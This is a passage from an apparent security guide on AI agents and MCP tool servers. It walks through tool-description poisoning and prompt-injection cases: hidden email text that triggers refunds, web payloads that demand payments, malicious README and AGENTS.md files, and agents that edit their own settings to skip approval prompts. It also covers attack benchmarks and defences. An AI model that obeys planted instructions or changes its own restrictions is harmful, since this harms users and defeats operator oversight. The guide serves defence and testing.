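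### Poisoning that lasts through a long task

Most tests of tool poisoning use short tasks. In *SEAL* (October 2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues tested whether it still works during a long one. They disguised a hostile tool as a translation aid and wrote its description so that the agent would call it whenever a certain garbled string appeared. They then gave agents a 20-round task and planted the string in a different round each time.

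The small model Qwen-2.5-7B ignored the simple version throughout, and the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B fell for it only in the early rounds. The researchers suspected that the models were losing track of the string as the context grew. To test this, they wrote the first few words of the model's reasoning themselves and mentioned the corrupted text there. The small model then called the hostile tool about 90 percent of the time.

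An attacker can't normally write the start of a model's reasoning, so Zhou and colleagues ran an automated search for strings that lead the model to write such an opening itself. The optimised attack succeeded 75 percent of the time on Qwen-2.5-7B across seven scenarios. They report that strings found on small models also worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

An attack counts as a success here if the agent called the hostile tool, even if it leaked nothing. This form of the attack requires the attacker both to get the tool installed and to plant text where the agent will read it. Simple poisoning doesn't always lose its effect. It worked on Llama-3.1-8B in 40 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the scenario, without any optimisation.

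Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o inspect tool descriptions before the agent could use them. The model caught every crude injection and raised no false alarms, but it missed all the SEAL descriptions, which resembled ordinary advice on handling errors.

### The dispute over local start commands

To start a tool server on the same machine, the host program uses a command in its configuration. Anthropic's developer kits pass this command to the operating system without checking that it starts a tool server, so any command will run, including one that deletes files. The host program gets an error when no server appears, but only after the command has run.

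In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical flaw in MCP's design. OX researchers ran commands on six live platforms and obtained ten entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, three of which had patches at publication. OX put the possible exposure at 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. These figures measure how widely people use the software, not how many systems an attacker could take over.

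Anthropic declined to change the design. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the company told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers and to make developers responsible for securing their code.

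Anthropic's argument holds for a developer who adds a server on their own computer and reads the command first, but not for LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows. OX Security found that LangFlow's settings page accepted start commands from people who hadn't logged in, so the machine's owner had no chance to refuse them. OX Security counted more than 915 copies of LangFlow on the public internet. The argument also fails for Windsurf, a coding program whose agent can edit its own configuration. A hostile web page led the agent to add a start command, which ran at once, and Windsurf didn't show the user the change.

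Hirschberg (2026), technology chief at ARMO, another security vendor, counters in *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"* that these are faults in LangFlow and Windsurf. Many common developer tools run commands from configuration files, and some ask for less permission than MCP does. VS Code, for instance, can run a command from a project's container settings when a developer merely opens the folder. On this view, running the command is normal behaviour, and the vulnerability arises when an outsider can write it. But Hirschberg concedes that such tools were designed assuming a person reviews the file first, and an agent that edits configuration files breaks that assumption.

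OX says that one change to the developer kits would have protected everyone downstream, either a fixed list of permitted commands or a setting that developers must switch on to allow arbitrary ones. OX's own research casts doubt on the list, because the AI-building platform Flowise already allowed only certain commands and the researchers got around this in one step by passing their instruction through a permitted program. The setting would at least have warned developers, with little downside, and Anthropic's objection isn't a reason to leave it out of the kits. But it wouldn't protect a product's users if the developer switched it on carelessly.

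A company should never let text from outsiders, or from the agent itself, become a command that starts a server. It also shouldn't wait for the Model Context Protocol to change, because the protocol's security policy refers to a list of intentional behaviours that the maintainers don't accept as vulnerabilities.

### How MCP's authorization rules changed

MCP's authorization rules protect against unauthorized calls to a tool server and misuse of tokens. Every release of the specification after the first has changed these rules, and Anthropic counts the July 2026 release as the fifth.

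| Version | Main change to authorization | What a server that stopped there lacks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; the protocol had no authorization rules | Any standard way to check who is calling |
| March 2025 | Added optional rules based on OAuth | A clear split between the tool server and the service that issues its tokens |
| June 2025 | Made that split, and required host programs to name the server a token is for | A standard way to request wider scope partway through a task |
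| November 2025 | Added such requests, and a new way for host programs to identify themselves | The July 2026 tightening |
| July 2026 | Deprecated the older way of registering host programs and tightened several checks | |

The June 2025 change closed a security gap. If a token doesn't name the server it is for, a hostile server that receives it may be able to use it on other servers.

The July 2026 change affects how an authorization server identifies a host program. Under the newer method, a program identifies itself by a web address where it publishes its details, whereas the older method let any program register itself on the spot. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* reports that the older method stays available for compatibility, and that the changelog lists three other stricter requirements as minor even though they matter to anyone running a server on the internet. Model Context Protocol (2026)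 describes the new rules as closer to the way organisations already use OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth.

Existing servers still have to be updated when a new specification comes out. The Agentic AI Foundation expects simple lookup servers to need only modest changes, but advises a broader review for servers that depend on sessions or run long jobs. Many servers haven't adopted even the early rules. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote servers in which 40.55 percent had no authentication.

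None of these versions would have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because a server can follow every authorization rule and still supply a poisoned description. The agent already had permission to send messages, so the hostile server didn't need a stolen token.

### The checks, in order

Suppose the shop wants its agent to track parcels and finds a suitable tool server from a small developer.

The shop should first check the source by finding the server that the delivery company recommends on its own site, then comparing the publisher and the exact package name. This catches imitated names, and it might have kept an unknown "fact of the day" server away from someone's WhatsApp account. A registry listing isn't enough, since nine of the eleven registries OX tried accepted its harmless test entry. Checking the source also doesn't protect the shop if the publisher turns hostile or someone steals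 the publisher's account.

Next the shop checks whether the server is maintained. The NSA notes that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers, so newly found flaws may stay unfixed. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in a WhatsApp tool server, which may or may not be the one in the demonstration. According to *CVE-2026-46555* from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, any program running under the same user account, including another tool server, could use the flaw to send messages and read private files. Version 0.2.1 fixed the flaw, which would have remained if the project had been abandoned. Good maintenance doesn't show that a maintainer is trustworthy, because an attacker can also release timely updates.

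The NSA advises organisations that audit code to give tool servers their strictest review. The fact-of-the-day server's code contained the instruction to switch descriptions, so a reviewer who read it would have found the second one. With a remote server, the shop usually can't see the code and can review only the descriptions. Automated scanning helps only partly. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they mentioned another tool by name. A person should also read the descriptions, including those of the parameters, and ask why, for example, a parcel tracker mentions email or refunds.

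After reviewing a version, the shop should install exactly that version and turn off automatic updates. This keeps out hostile code that a publisher adds later. It wouldn't have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because the same version contained both descriptions. A fixed version also misses security patches, so someone has to follow vulnerability notices and review each update before installing it. The operator of a remote server can change it at any time, whatever the shop does.

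A stored hash deals with that problem for descriptions. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and in practice any edit to the text produces a different one. The host program, or a gateway in front of it, stores a hash of each tool's description and parameters at approval. Whenever it fetches the tool list again, it compares the hashes before passing anything to the model. This check would have detected the WhatsApp switch at the second launch. It doesn't detect a description that was hostile from the start, a server that keeps its description but changes what its code does, or hostile text in a tool's results.

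The comparison is useful only if a mismatch blocks the tool until a person approves the change. Hirschberg points to direnv as a model. It loads a project folder's settings from a file and, after any edit to that file, refuses to run until the user approves the new contents. For the parcel tracker, the host program should show the full old and new descriptions side by side. A user who saw instructions about WhatsApp added to a fact-of-the-day tool would have had good reason to refuse. But if harmless updates trigger approval requests every week, employees will start approving them without reading, so the shop should assign the reviews to one person who understands the tools.

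Isolation can mean confining a server's code or keeping servers apart. A sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a program can use, would limit the damage from a malicious start command and could have kept other programs away from the flawed WhatsApp server. It would not have stopped the WhatsApp demonstration, because the hostile server only had to supply text. The outgoing filter that the NSA recommends would probably not have stopped it either, because the data left through WhatsApp, which the user had allowed. Connecting the unknown server to a separate agent with no access to messages would have prevented the attack. The shop could likewise connect its parcel tracker to a separate agent and pass only the delivery status to the support agent, though this would be less convenient.

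These precautions cover only the servers the shop knows about. An employee may have added another one to try it out, or left a test server running without a login. The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of servers and their versions and scanning the network regularly, because servers can change the ports they use. A scan could find an exposed copy of LangFlow, but it won't find a local server that exchanges text directly with its host program and opens no network port, so the shop also has to search the configuration files on employees' computers. An approved server with a poisoned description will pass the scan, which detects unknown or exposed servers but doesn't check how their text might affect a model's actions.

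## Hostile instructions that arrive through tools

A tool server can pass every check and still deliver hostile text. For example, the shop's mailbox server is working correctly when it returns an email from a criminal. To carry out this kind of prompt injection, an attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it, and doesn't need a flaw in the tool or access to the shop's systems.

### From an email to a refund

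Suppose the shop has ignored its table of permissions and lets the agent issue refunds without an employee's approval. A customer who paid 42.00 for a kettle wants to keep it and get the money back. The customer emails an ordinary complaint about late delivery and adds, in white text on a white background, a fake note from the shop's returns desk. According to the note, the warehouse has received the kettle and the next step is a full refund.

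An employee asks the agent to deal with the morning's messages. The agent reads the inbox, and the mailbox server returns the email as plain text, including the hidden passage. The employee would see only the complaint on screen. The host program adds the full text to the model's context and labels it as a tool result.

The model now generates its next output one text token at a time, and everything in the context influences each token. The context contains the shop's instruction to refund customers whose returns have arrived, and a statement that this return has arrived. A refund call is a likely continuation, so the model writes one with the correct order number and amount.

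After that, every component works normally, because the parameters and the token are valid and the order is real. The money goes back to the customer's card, and the log shows an ordinary refund.

The limits in the shop's table would reduce the damage. Refunds go only to the original card and never exceed the order's price, so a stranger who bought nothing receives no money. Employee approval helps if the employee sees independent evidence, so the approval screen should show the warehouse's own record of the return. If it shows only the agent's summary, "return received, refund due", the employee is reading the attacker's claim as repeated by the agent.

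Text from a web page, a file or a database can trigger an action in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two real campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. The attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings, then placed instructions off-screen or in metadata that only machines read. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and directed coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. When Zscaler ran its own agent on the site with each of 26 models, four made the payment.

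Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that another company, Forcepoint, found ten such texts on live websites. Some were fairly harmless, such as an instruction to credit a particular person with the page's content. One contained a payment link, a fixed sum of $5,000 and full instructions for completing the transaction. An agent with saved payment details can carry out those instructions, unlike one that can only summarise pages.

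### Why a model can't reliably separate data from instructions

Databases once had a similar weakness. A visitor to a website could type a database command into the surname box, and a badly written site would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so the database never interprets a surname as a command.

A language model receives instructions, data and labels as one sequence of text tokens, with no separate channel for instructions. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) calls this mixing of code and data the fundamental problem. Training can make a model tend to give less weight to text labelled as a tool result, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will always do so.

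Better labels wouldn't solve the whole problem, because agents often have to follow instructions they find. Programmers put setup instructions in a README file, and a coding agent that ignored them couldn't install the software. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added a malicious step to 500 such files. Agents carried out the step about 84 percent of the time when it was phrased as a direct command, and about 91 percent of the time when it was placed two links away from the README. Fifteen people each reviewed three of the documents, and none identified the malicious step.

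Hostile text can be polite. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click Agentic Browser Attack Can Delete Entire Google Drive Using Crafted Emails* (2025) reports that the security company Straiker showed that an email could lead the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser to delete the files in a user's Google Drive. The user had asked the agent to check the inbox and complete any recent organising tasks, and the attacker's email described the deletions as routine tidying. The attack fits the usual definition of prompt injection, although the article says it is neither that nor a jailbreak. The email contains none of the phrases that a simple filter looks for.

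Some harmful instructions were written in good faith. Many companies publish a file called llms.txt that explains to agents how to install their software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that the firm Pandex checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 references to software packages that were missing, misnamed or out of date. Some of the missing names were open for anyone to register. Pandex registered some with harmless test code, and an agent ran it within four minutes. GPT-5 Luna and Sol ran the code at least 90 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 on medium effort ran it 30 percent of the time. The attack contains no hostile text, so a model that recognised every prompt injection could still run an attacker's code.

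### How tools make jailbreaks worse

In an ordinary chat, a person attempting a jailbreak types it into the message box. An agent with tools also reads emails, web pages, files and database records, so people who can't talk to it directly can still attempt one. For example, a customer's delivery note might argue that the shop's privacy rule doesn't apply to this order. If the model accepts the argument, the attack is both a prompt injection and a jailbreak.

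Tests of prompt injection cover some of this, because many of them have plainly harmful goals, such as destroying data. But they measure how often the agent carries out the planted instruction, not whether it did so because it abandoned one of its rules or because it mistook the instruction for part of its task.

Tools also let someone split harmful work into calls that look harmless. An employee could ask a shop's agent for all recent deliveries to one street, then which of those customers asked the courier to hold their parcels over the holidays, then their house numbers. Each lookup is routine, but together they produce a list of empty houses. If the employee spreads the questions over several sessions or agents, no model has the whole plan in its context.

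The closest published measurement is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic took a version with less training in refusing harmful requests and gave it tools to run a social media campaign, including tools for creating accounts and posting. In a simulation of voter suppression lasting several weeks, its median score was 29.5 out of 32. The fully trained version refused. The test shows that the model can sustain a long harmful project through tools, and that with full training it refuses when it knows the purpose. The test doesn't measure how often the model would help if someone requested the same campaign in small, innocent-looking steps.

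A jailbroken chatbot might explain how to monitor someone's phone without their knowledge, whereas a jailbroken agent might write the software and install it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in Claude Code on 61 malicious requests, ten times each, and it refused 90.3 percent of the time. On 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, it refused 85.7 percent, compared with 93.75 percent for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in its products. The tests also measured responses to harmful requests rather than to jailbreak techniques, so a skilled attacker could get more through.

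The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify, so a shop employee who claims to have the manager's permission may be able to do more than they should. The refund server can look up the employee's actual permissions, which the model can't reliably do from the conversation.

### Attack rates in late 2026

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of simulated office tasks, was for a time the usual way to measure prompt injection. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, built a newer benchmark with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and with model developers. It ran public competitions in which people wrote injections against leading models, then chose 1,804 entries that worked on several models, across 37 scenarios. The attacker's goals include stealing private data and making unauthorised payments.

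Anthropic's card gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a set number of tries:

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2 percent within 15 tries. Most of the rest were between 24 and 53 percent. The choice of model therefore makes a large difference, as it did in the tests of poisoned tool descriptions.

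The comparison is fairer than most that vendors publish. Gray Swan ran the tests, and Anthropic left out any model that competitors had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection, while the others may have had their makers' protections. However, a cybersecurity safety filter passed about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to an older model, Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded at about the same rate on both models, with five successes in 7,124 runs altogether.

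People had refined the attacks in this benchmark against other models, and Gray Swan replayed them without adapting them to the model under test. The low figures for Fable 5.1 show how well it resists a large collection of known attacks, but an attacker who studies it specifically may do better. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, whose system card also has a section on prompt injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), so a company choosing a model now should compare the newer results.

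How often attacks succeed also depends on how the agent works. Within 15 tries, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1 percent of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3 percent in coding and 0.0 percent when it called tools. The gap was wider for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded 78.6 percent of the time, or 57.1 percent with safeguards switched on. The shop's agent calls tools directly, the method against which attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded least often, and the shop should be wary of any upgrade that has the agent click through websites instead.

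Other tests find much higher rates. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) hid attacks in bug reports of the kind that programmers routinely ask coding agents to fix. They generated 696 hostile variants of six reports from two real software projects. Attacks aimed at the file in which a project keeps its instructions for coding agents succeeded 79 percent of the time. A bug report is a request to change the code, so an agent has good reason to act on it.

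### Forever Security's test of coding agents

In October 2026 the security company Forever Security found that someone was already using such an attack. The company published its findings on 22 October in a post titled *Markdown Is the New Executable*, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). Forever's software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious package. The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, traced the instruction to install it to a text file named AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder.

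Developers put an AGENTS.md file in a project folder to tell coding agents how to work on the project. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a malicious one in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The location mattered because a website can save a file there without a click or any permission. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a downloaded text file. Nobody knew how this file had reached the computer.

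Weizman and Samet opened Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a folder containing the file and gave it an ordinary task. In more than 90 percent of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and installed the package named in the file before starting the task. In most attempts the researchers replaced the malicious package with a harmless one that opened a calculator, and they ran the real one once on an isolated virtual machine. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there.

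The file was long and dull, with about 13 kilobytes of what looked like engineering guidelines. The researchers found that Codex refuses a short request to install the package. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened.

The attacker had written the file for Codex. Weizman and Samet tested Claude Code with their own version, written as a CLAUDE.md file, Claude Code's equivalent, and found Claude much harder to fool. The version that worked contained an instruction to make a small settings change, described as connecting to the company's internal gateway. Claude Code made the change about half the time. The change sent its requests to a server the researchers controlled, along with the user's login token, which let them use the victim's account. In about a fifth of tests, they could also run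 commands on the computer within the same session.

The results don't rank the two products, because the researchers tested them with different files and different goals. The reported rates also don't include the number of attempts, and Forever sells protection against such attacks. But the file on the customer's computer was real, and it exploits something customers actually do. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that half of Forever's customers at least sometimes run an agent in their Downloads folder, and that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times.

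The rate of about 50 percent for Claude Code is much higher than the 0.3 percent that Gray Swan measured for Fable 5.1 in coding. One reason is that Weizman and Samet wrote their file specifically for Claude Code. Another is that Claude Code treats a CLAUDE.md file as instructions from the project's owner, so resistance to instructions in ordinary data gives less protection. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the researchers say that the agents were working as designed and that there is nothing to patch. They advise people never to start an agent in the Downloads folder, to read any instruction file they didn't write, and to check the agent's settings for addresses they don't recognise.

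Checking instruction files isn't enough, because an ordinary README can also carry hostile instructions. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how the institute's researchers attacked Claude Code and Codex through other people's code. According to The Hacker News (2026), they added text to a README recommending that a security script be run. When a user asked for security testing of the project, the agent ran the script, which started the attacker's program. The user saw no warning or approval box.

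An injection that changes an agent's settings can switch off later checks. Maloyan and Namiot describe a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Text in a bug report could lead Copilot to edit its settings so that it no longer asked the user to approve tool calls. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring the user to turn on automatic approval personally. An agent should never be able to write to the file that holds its restrictions.

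### What a test without a successful attack proves

Suppose the shop tries 300 hostile emails on its agent and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each email has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 1 percent. The shop can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the success rate is no higher than about 1 percent. When no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives approximately this limit.

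Even if only 1 percent of attempts succeed, an attacker can keep trying, because emails cost almost nothing to send. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 63 percent of the time. To lower the upper limit on the success rate to 0.1 percent, the shop would need about 3,000 tests without a success. If the true rate were at that limit, an attacker with 1,000 tries would again have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

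By the same arithmetic, the published result of no successful attacks in 200 coding attempts against Opus 4.6 is consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.5 percent. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, a rate of about 0.07 percent. At that rate, an attacker who sends one email to each of a thousand companies has about an even chance of fooling at least one agent. Anthropic also points out that the attacker doesn't need to choose a target, because the same email works on every vulnerable agent that reads it.

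These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. The 696 variants in *IssueTrojanBench* come from six original reports, so they provide much less information than 696 separate attacks would. Dependence can also make repeated attempts less effective. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 through the screen had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25 tries. The measured success rate after 200 tries was 78.6 percent, which suggests that attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost always failed in others.

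The limit of 1 percent also assumes that real attacks resemble the ones in the test. An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption by changing the text after each failure. They can pay for the same model, build a similar agent, try thousands of emails on it, and send the shop only the one that worked. That email has a high chance of success and is unlike any of the shop's 300 tests.

Maloyan and Namiot cite results from Nasr and colleagues that show how large this effect can be. In earlier reports, fewer than 3 to 12 percent of attacks got past six systems for detecting prompt injection. When Nasr and colleagues used automated searches to adapt the attacks to each system, between 78 and 93 percent got through. Maloyan and Namiot's collection should be read with some care, because it gives the number of attack techniques as 42 in the summary and 31 in the introduction, and the systems date from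 2025 or before. But the gap is so large that a low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence of how well a system would stop a determined attacker.

The shop should still run the tests. If 20 of 300 attacks succeed, the agent isn't ready, and repeating the test after each change of model or tools can show whether the agent has become more vulnerable. For a better estimate of the real risk, the shop can hire testers who know how the agent works, let them revise their attacks, and record how many tries they needed.

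### What each defence guarantees and costs

There are three main kinds of defence against prompt injection.

| Defence | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | Nothing, though it can make attacks much rarer | Little for the shop, since the model provider does the work |
| Filtering text and tool calls | Nothing against attacks designed to get past the filter | False alarms and extra processing |
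| Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions | Hostile text can't add a tool call to the plan | Less flexibility, and rules that someone has to write |

Model providers train models to give the deploying company's instructions the highest priority, followed by the user's and then text from tools. Maloyan and Namiot cite two training methods that make attacks less successful. SecAlign reduced the attack success rate from 96 to 2 percent, and StruQ, which marks instructions and data as separate channels, reduced it to below 2 percent. Gray Swan's results suggest that commercial models are improving too. The attack success rate within 15 tries fell from 6.5 percent for Fable 5 to 1.0 percent for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released three months later.

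Training is the easiest protection for a company to get, because it comes with the model. But a company can't inspect what the model has learned, and a new version may be worse in some situations. A model trained to ignore every instruction in outside text would also be useless for setting up software or answering customers.

Filters can examine text before the model reads it, or tool calls before they run. Anthropic uses both kinds in many of its products. One looks for text in tool results that resembles an instruction, and in Claude Code's automatic mode another blocks potentially dangerous calls. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both. That makes an attack harder, but even with safeguards, more than half of the attacks delivered through the screen against Opus 4.6 succeeded by the 200th try.

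A strict filter also blocks harmless text. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against poisoned tool descriptions and found that one detector flagged 85.53 percent of harmless descriptions. Three other defences let more than 55 percent of attacks through in a test with GPT-4o, an older model. The README study also found false alarms, because ordinary setup instructions contain the commands and file paths that simple scanners treat as suspicious. At the shop, a false alarm leaves a real customer without an answer until an employee looks at the email.

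Some newer filters have almost perfect reported results. Maloyan and Namiot mention a set of cooperating models that stopped all 55 types of attack in its developers' tests, and a filter called PromptArmor with error rates below 1 percent. They note, however, that few tests have pitted PromptArmor against adaptive attackers. Given the results from Nasr and colleagues, such figures are hard to rely on until someone has seriously tried to get past the filter.

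Better information sometimes helps more than another filter. In the second campaign Zscaler described, a fake website posed as DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracking service. Two models rated the fake site as genuine when they assessed it on its own, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the real site. Likewise, the shop can have its agent check a customer's claim against the warehouse's records instead of judging whether the email sounds honest.

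The third kind of defence limits what a model can do if hostile text fools it. The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses two models. One reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program listing the tool calls the task needs. The other reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values, such as a date or an invoice number. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every call against rules the deploying company has set.

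For example, an employee asks the agent to find the kettle supplier's latest invoice and send it to the shop's accountant. The first model writes a program that searches the mailbox, finds the accountant in the address book and sends the file. If the invoice contains an instruction to send the customer database to a stranger, the second model may be fooled, but it can't make a tool call, and the program has no step that reads the database.

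The attacker can still supply false values. If the employee had asked the agent to send the invoice "to the address in Anna's last email", an attacker who could forge that email could choose the address. CaMeL's software would have a record that the address came from an email, and could block the call or ask the employee if somebody had written a rule for that case.

Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security. Agents without CaMeL also fail some tasks, so its design doesn't account for all of the remaining 23 percent. The proof shows that the software prevents untrusted text from changing the planned calls or sending data where the rules forbid it. It doesn't show that a value is true or that the rules are sensible.

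CaMeL's plan has to be complete before the agent reads any outside text, which is awkward when one step depends on what the last one found. FIDES, a later design from Microsoft researchers, lets the agent adapt its plan as it goes. It labels data by how far the company trusts it and how confidential it is. Once untrusted text enters the planning model's context, the software blocks any tool call that the rules allow only in trusted contexts, so the agent may lose access to a tool halfway through a task.

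The shop's support agent is difficult for both designs because an employee who says "deal with the new emails" hasn't said what to do, and the right action depends on what each customer wants. The shop can solve this by writing the plans itself. A model without tools reads each email and fills in a form with the order number and one of a few reasons, such as "broken" or "never arrived". Ordinary code then looks up the order, checks the warehouse's records and prepares a refund for an employee to approve.

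With this arrangement, the hidden note from the supposed returns desk could at most put the wrong reason on the form, and the warehouse's records would show that no kettle had come back. A model still has to write the reply, and hostile text in the email could get it to promise the customer a generous discount. The reply goes only to the address stored with the order, so the shop risks making an embarrassing promise rather than leaking other people's data.

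The drawback is that the agent handles fewer emails by itself. A request to exchange a kettle for a toaster and change the delivery address doesn't fit the form, so an employee has to answer it. The form also can't detect a customer's lie about a broken kettle, but the shop can deal with this ordinary fraud as it would without an agent, by asking for a photograph or the return of the kettle before it pays.

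## Limiting how fast an agent can call tools

An agent that ignores every hostile email can still do damage by repeating an action. A fault in the shop's code or a model stuck in a loop can cause hundreds of valid refund calls before anyone checks. A rate limit caps the number of calls per unit of time, which gives people a chance to notice the problem.

### Provider limits and operator limits

Suppose the payment company accepts at most 100 calls a minute from the shop. It sets this limit to protect its servers and its other customers, and it can change the limit for commercial reasons. The limit hardly protects the shop, because an agent that pays 100 wrong refunds of 42.00 every minute stays within it and costs the shop 252,000 in an hour.

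The shop, as the agent's operator, therefore needs its own limit, based on how many refunds it normally makes. If its busiest hour last year had 60 refunds, a cap of 90 an hour leaves room for a busier hour. The shop should enforce the cap in a gateway rather than in the model's instructions.

A refusal from the payment company usually means that calls are arriving too quickly, and waiting solves the problem. If the agents reach the shop's own refund cap, either something has gone wrong or customers are returning an unusual number of kettles. An employee should find out which before the agents issue more refunds.

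### Why limits built for people fail

Zavodchik, Fogel and Atias of the internet security company Akamai write in *The Other Side of the MCP Threat Conversation* that an agent may quickly make hundreds of tool calls while other agents call the same server. They think limits designed for people are too loose for agents overall and too strict in the wrong places. For example, a limit of five calls a second blocks an agent that looks up ten orders at once and then pauses, but it lets an agent stuck in a loop make 432,000 calls a day.

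Demand from AI agents can quickly outgrow a service's capacity plans. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* reports that GitHub began expanding its capacity tenfold in October 2025 and by February 2026 decided it needed a thirtyfold increase.

Agents that share an account can also block each other. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) started 11 Claude Code agents at once with one shared API key. Three failed with connection errors after each had used about 45,000 tokens. The researchers say all 11 would have finished if the agents had started five seconds apart.

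Some agents split a job among sub-agents that work at the same time. If the shop limits each session separately, an agent that starts ten sub-agents gets ten more allowances. Limits per account have the same weakness when an agent can open accounts. Mesazhi's *OpenAI konfirmon se agjentët e inteligjencës artificiale shkaktuan ndërprerje të një shërbimi*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes how agents that OpenAI was testing overloaded the software library RubyGems through a stream of new accounts, and how the library suspended sign-ups for four days.

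A limit shared by too many users can delay all of them. GitHub (2026) reports that a bug applied one installation's limit to everybody, delaying about 84 percent of new agent sessions. Waits reached 54 minutes, instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds. GitHub fixed the problem in April by giving each installation of its software separate credentials.

### The token bucket

The usual way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket algorithm. Its tokens are called permits here to avoid confusion with credentials and units of text. The bucket holds up to *B* permits and gains *R* new ones each second until it is full. Each call uses one permit. If the bucket is empty, the call waits or fails.

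At the start of any period of *t* seconds, the bucket holds at most *B* permits, and it gains at most *R* × *t* more during the period. So at most *B* + *R* × *t* calls can pass. With a capacity of 10 and a refill of one permit a second, up to 19 calls can pass in nine seconds.

PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds to a single call. This bucket would have allowed that call and 18 others. A rate limit contains harm that builds up over many calls, so the shop still needs narrow permissions and human approval for any action that can do serious damage in one call.

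The capacity sets how large a burst can be, and the refill rate sets how much an agent can do over a long period. If an agent with a capacity of five refunds and a refill of six an hour goes wrong overnight, it can make at most 5 + 48 = 53 refunds in eight hours, worth 2,226.00 at 42.00 each. A smaller capacity would barely change that total, but the shop can lower it by slowing the refill or by capping the total amount directly.

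A simpler limit counts calls and resets the count to zero at the start of each clock minute. But with a limit of 100 calls per minute, an agent can make 100 calls in the last second of one minute and 100 more in the first second of the next. A token bucket with a small capacity prevents such bursts.

### What agents do when a service refuses a call

A service receiving too many calls typically returns error 429, "too many requests", and may include a Retry-After value specifying how long to wait. Ordinary software can set a timer for that wait, but a model that can only call tools has no clock, so it either makes another call or stops.

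Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models on 24 tasks in which a tool reported a rate limit but a repeated call would have succeeded immediately. When the error message included GitHub's wording, "Wait before retrying", the agents completed 6 percent of the tasks and usually ended their turn. They completed 88 percent when the message instead included an instruction to wait a few seconds and the name of the call to repeat.

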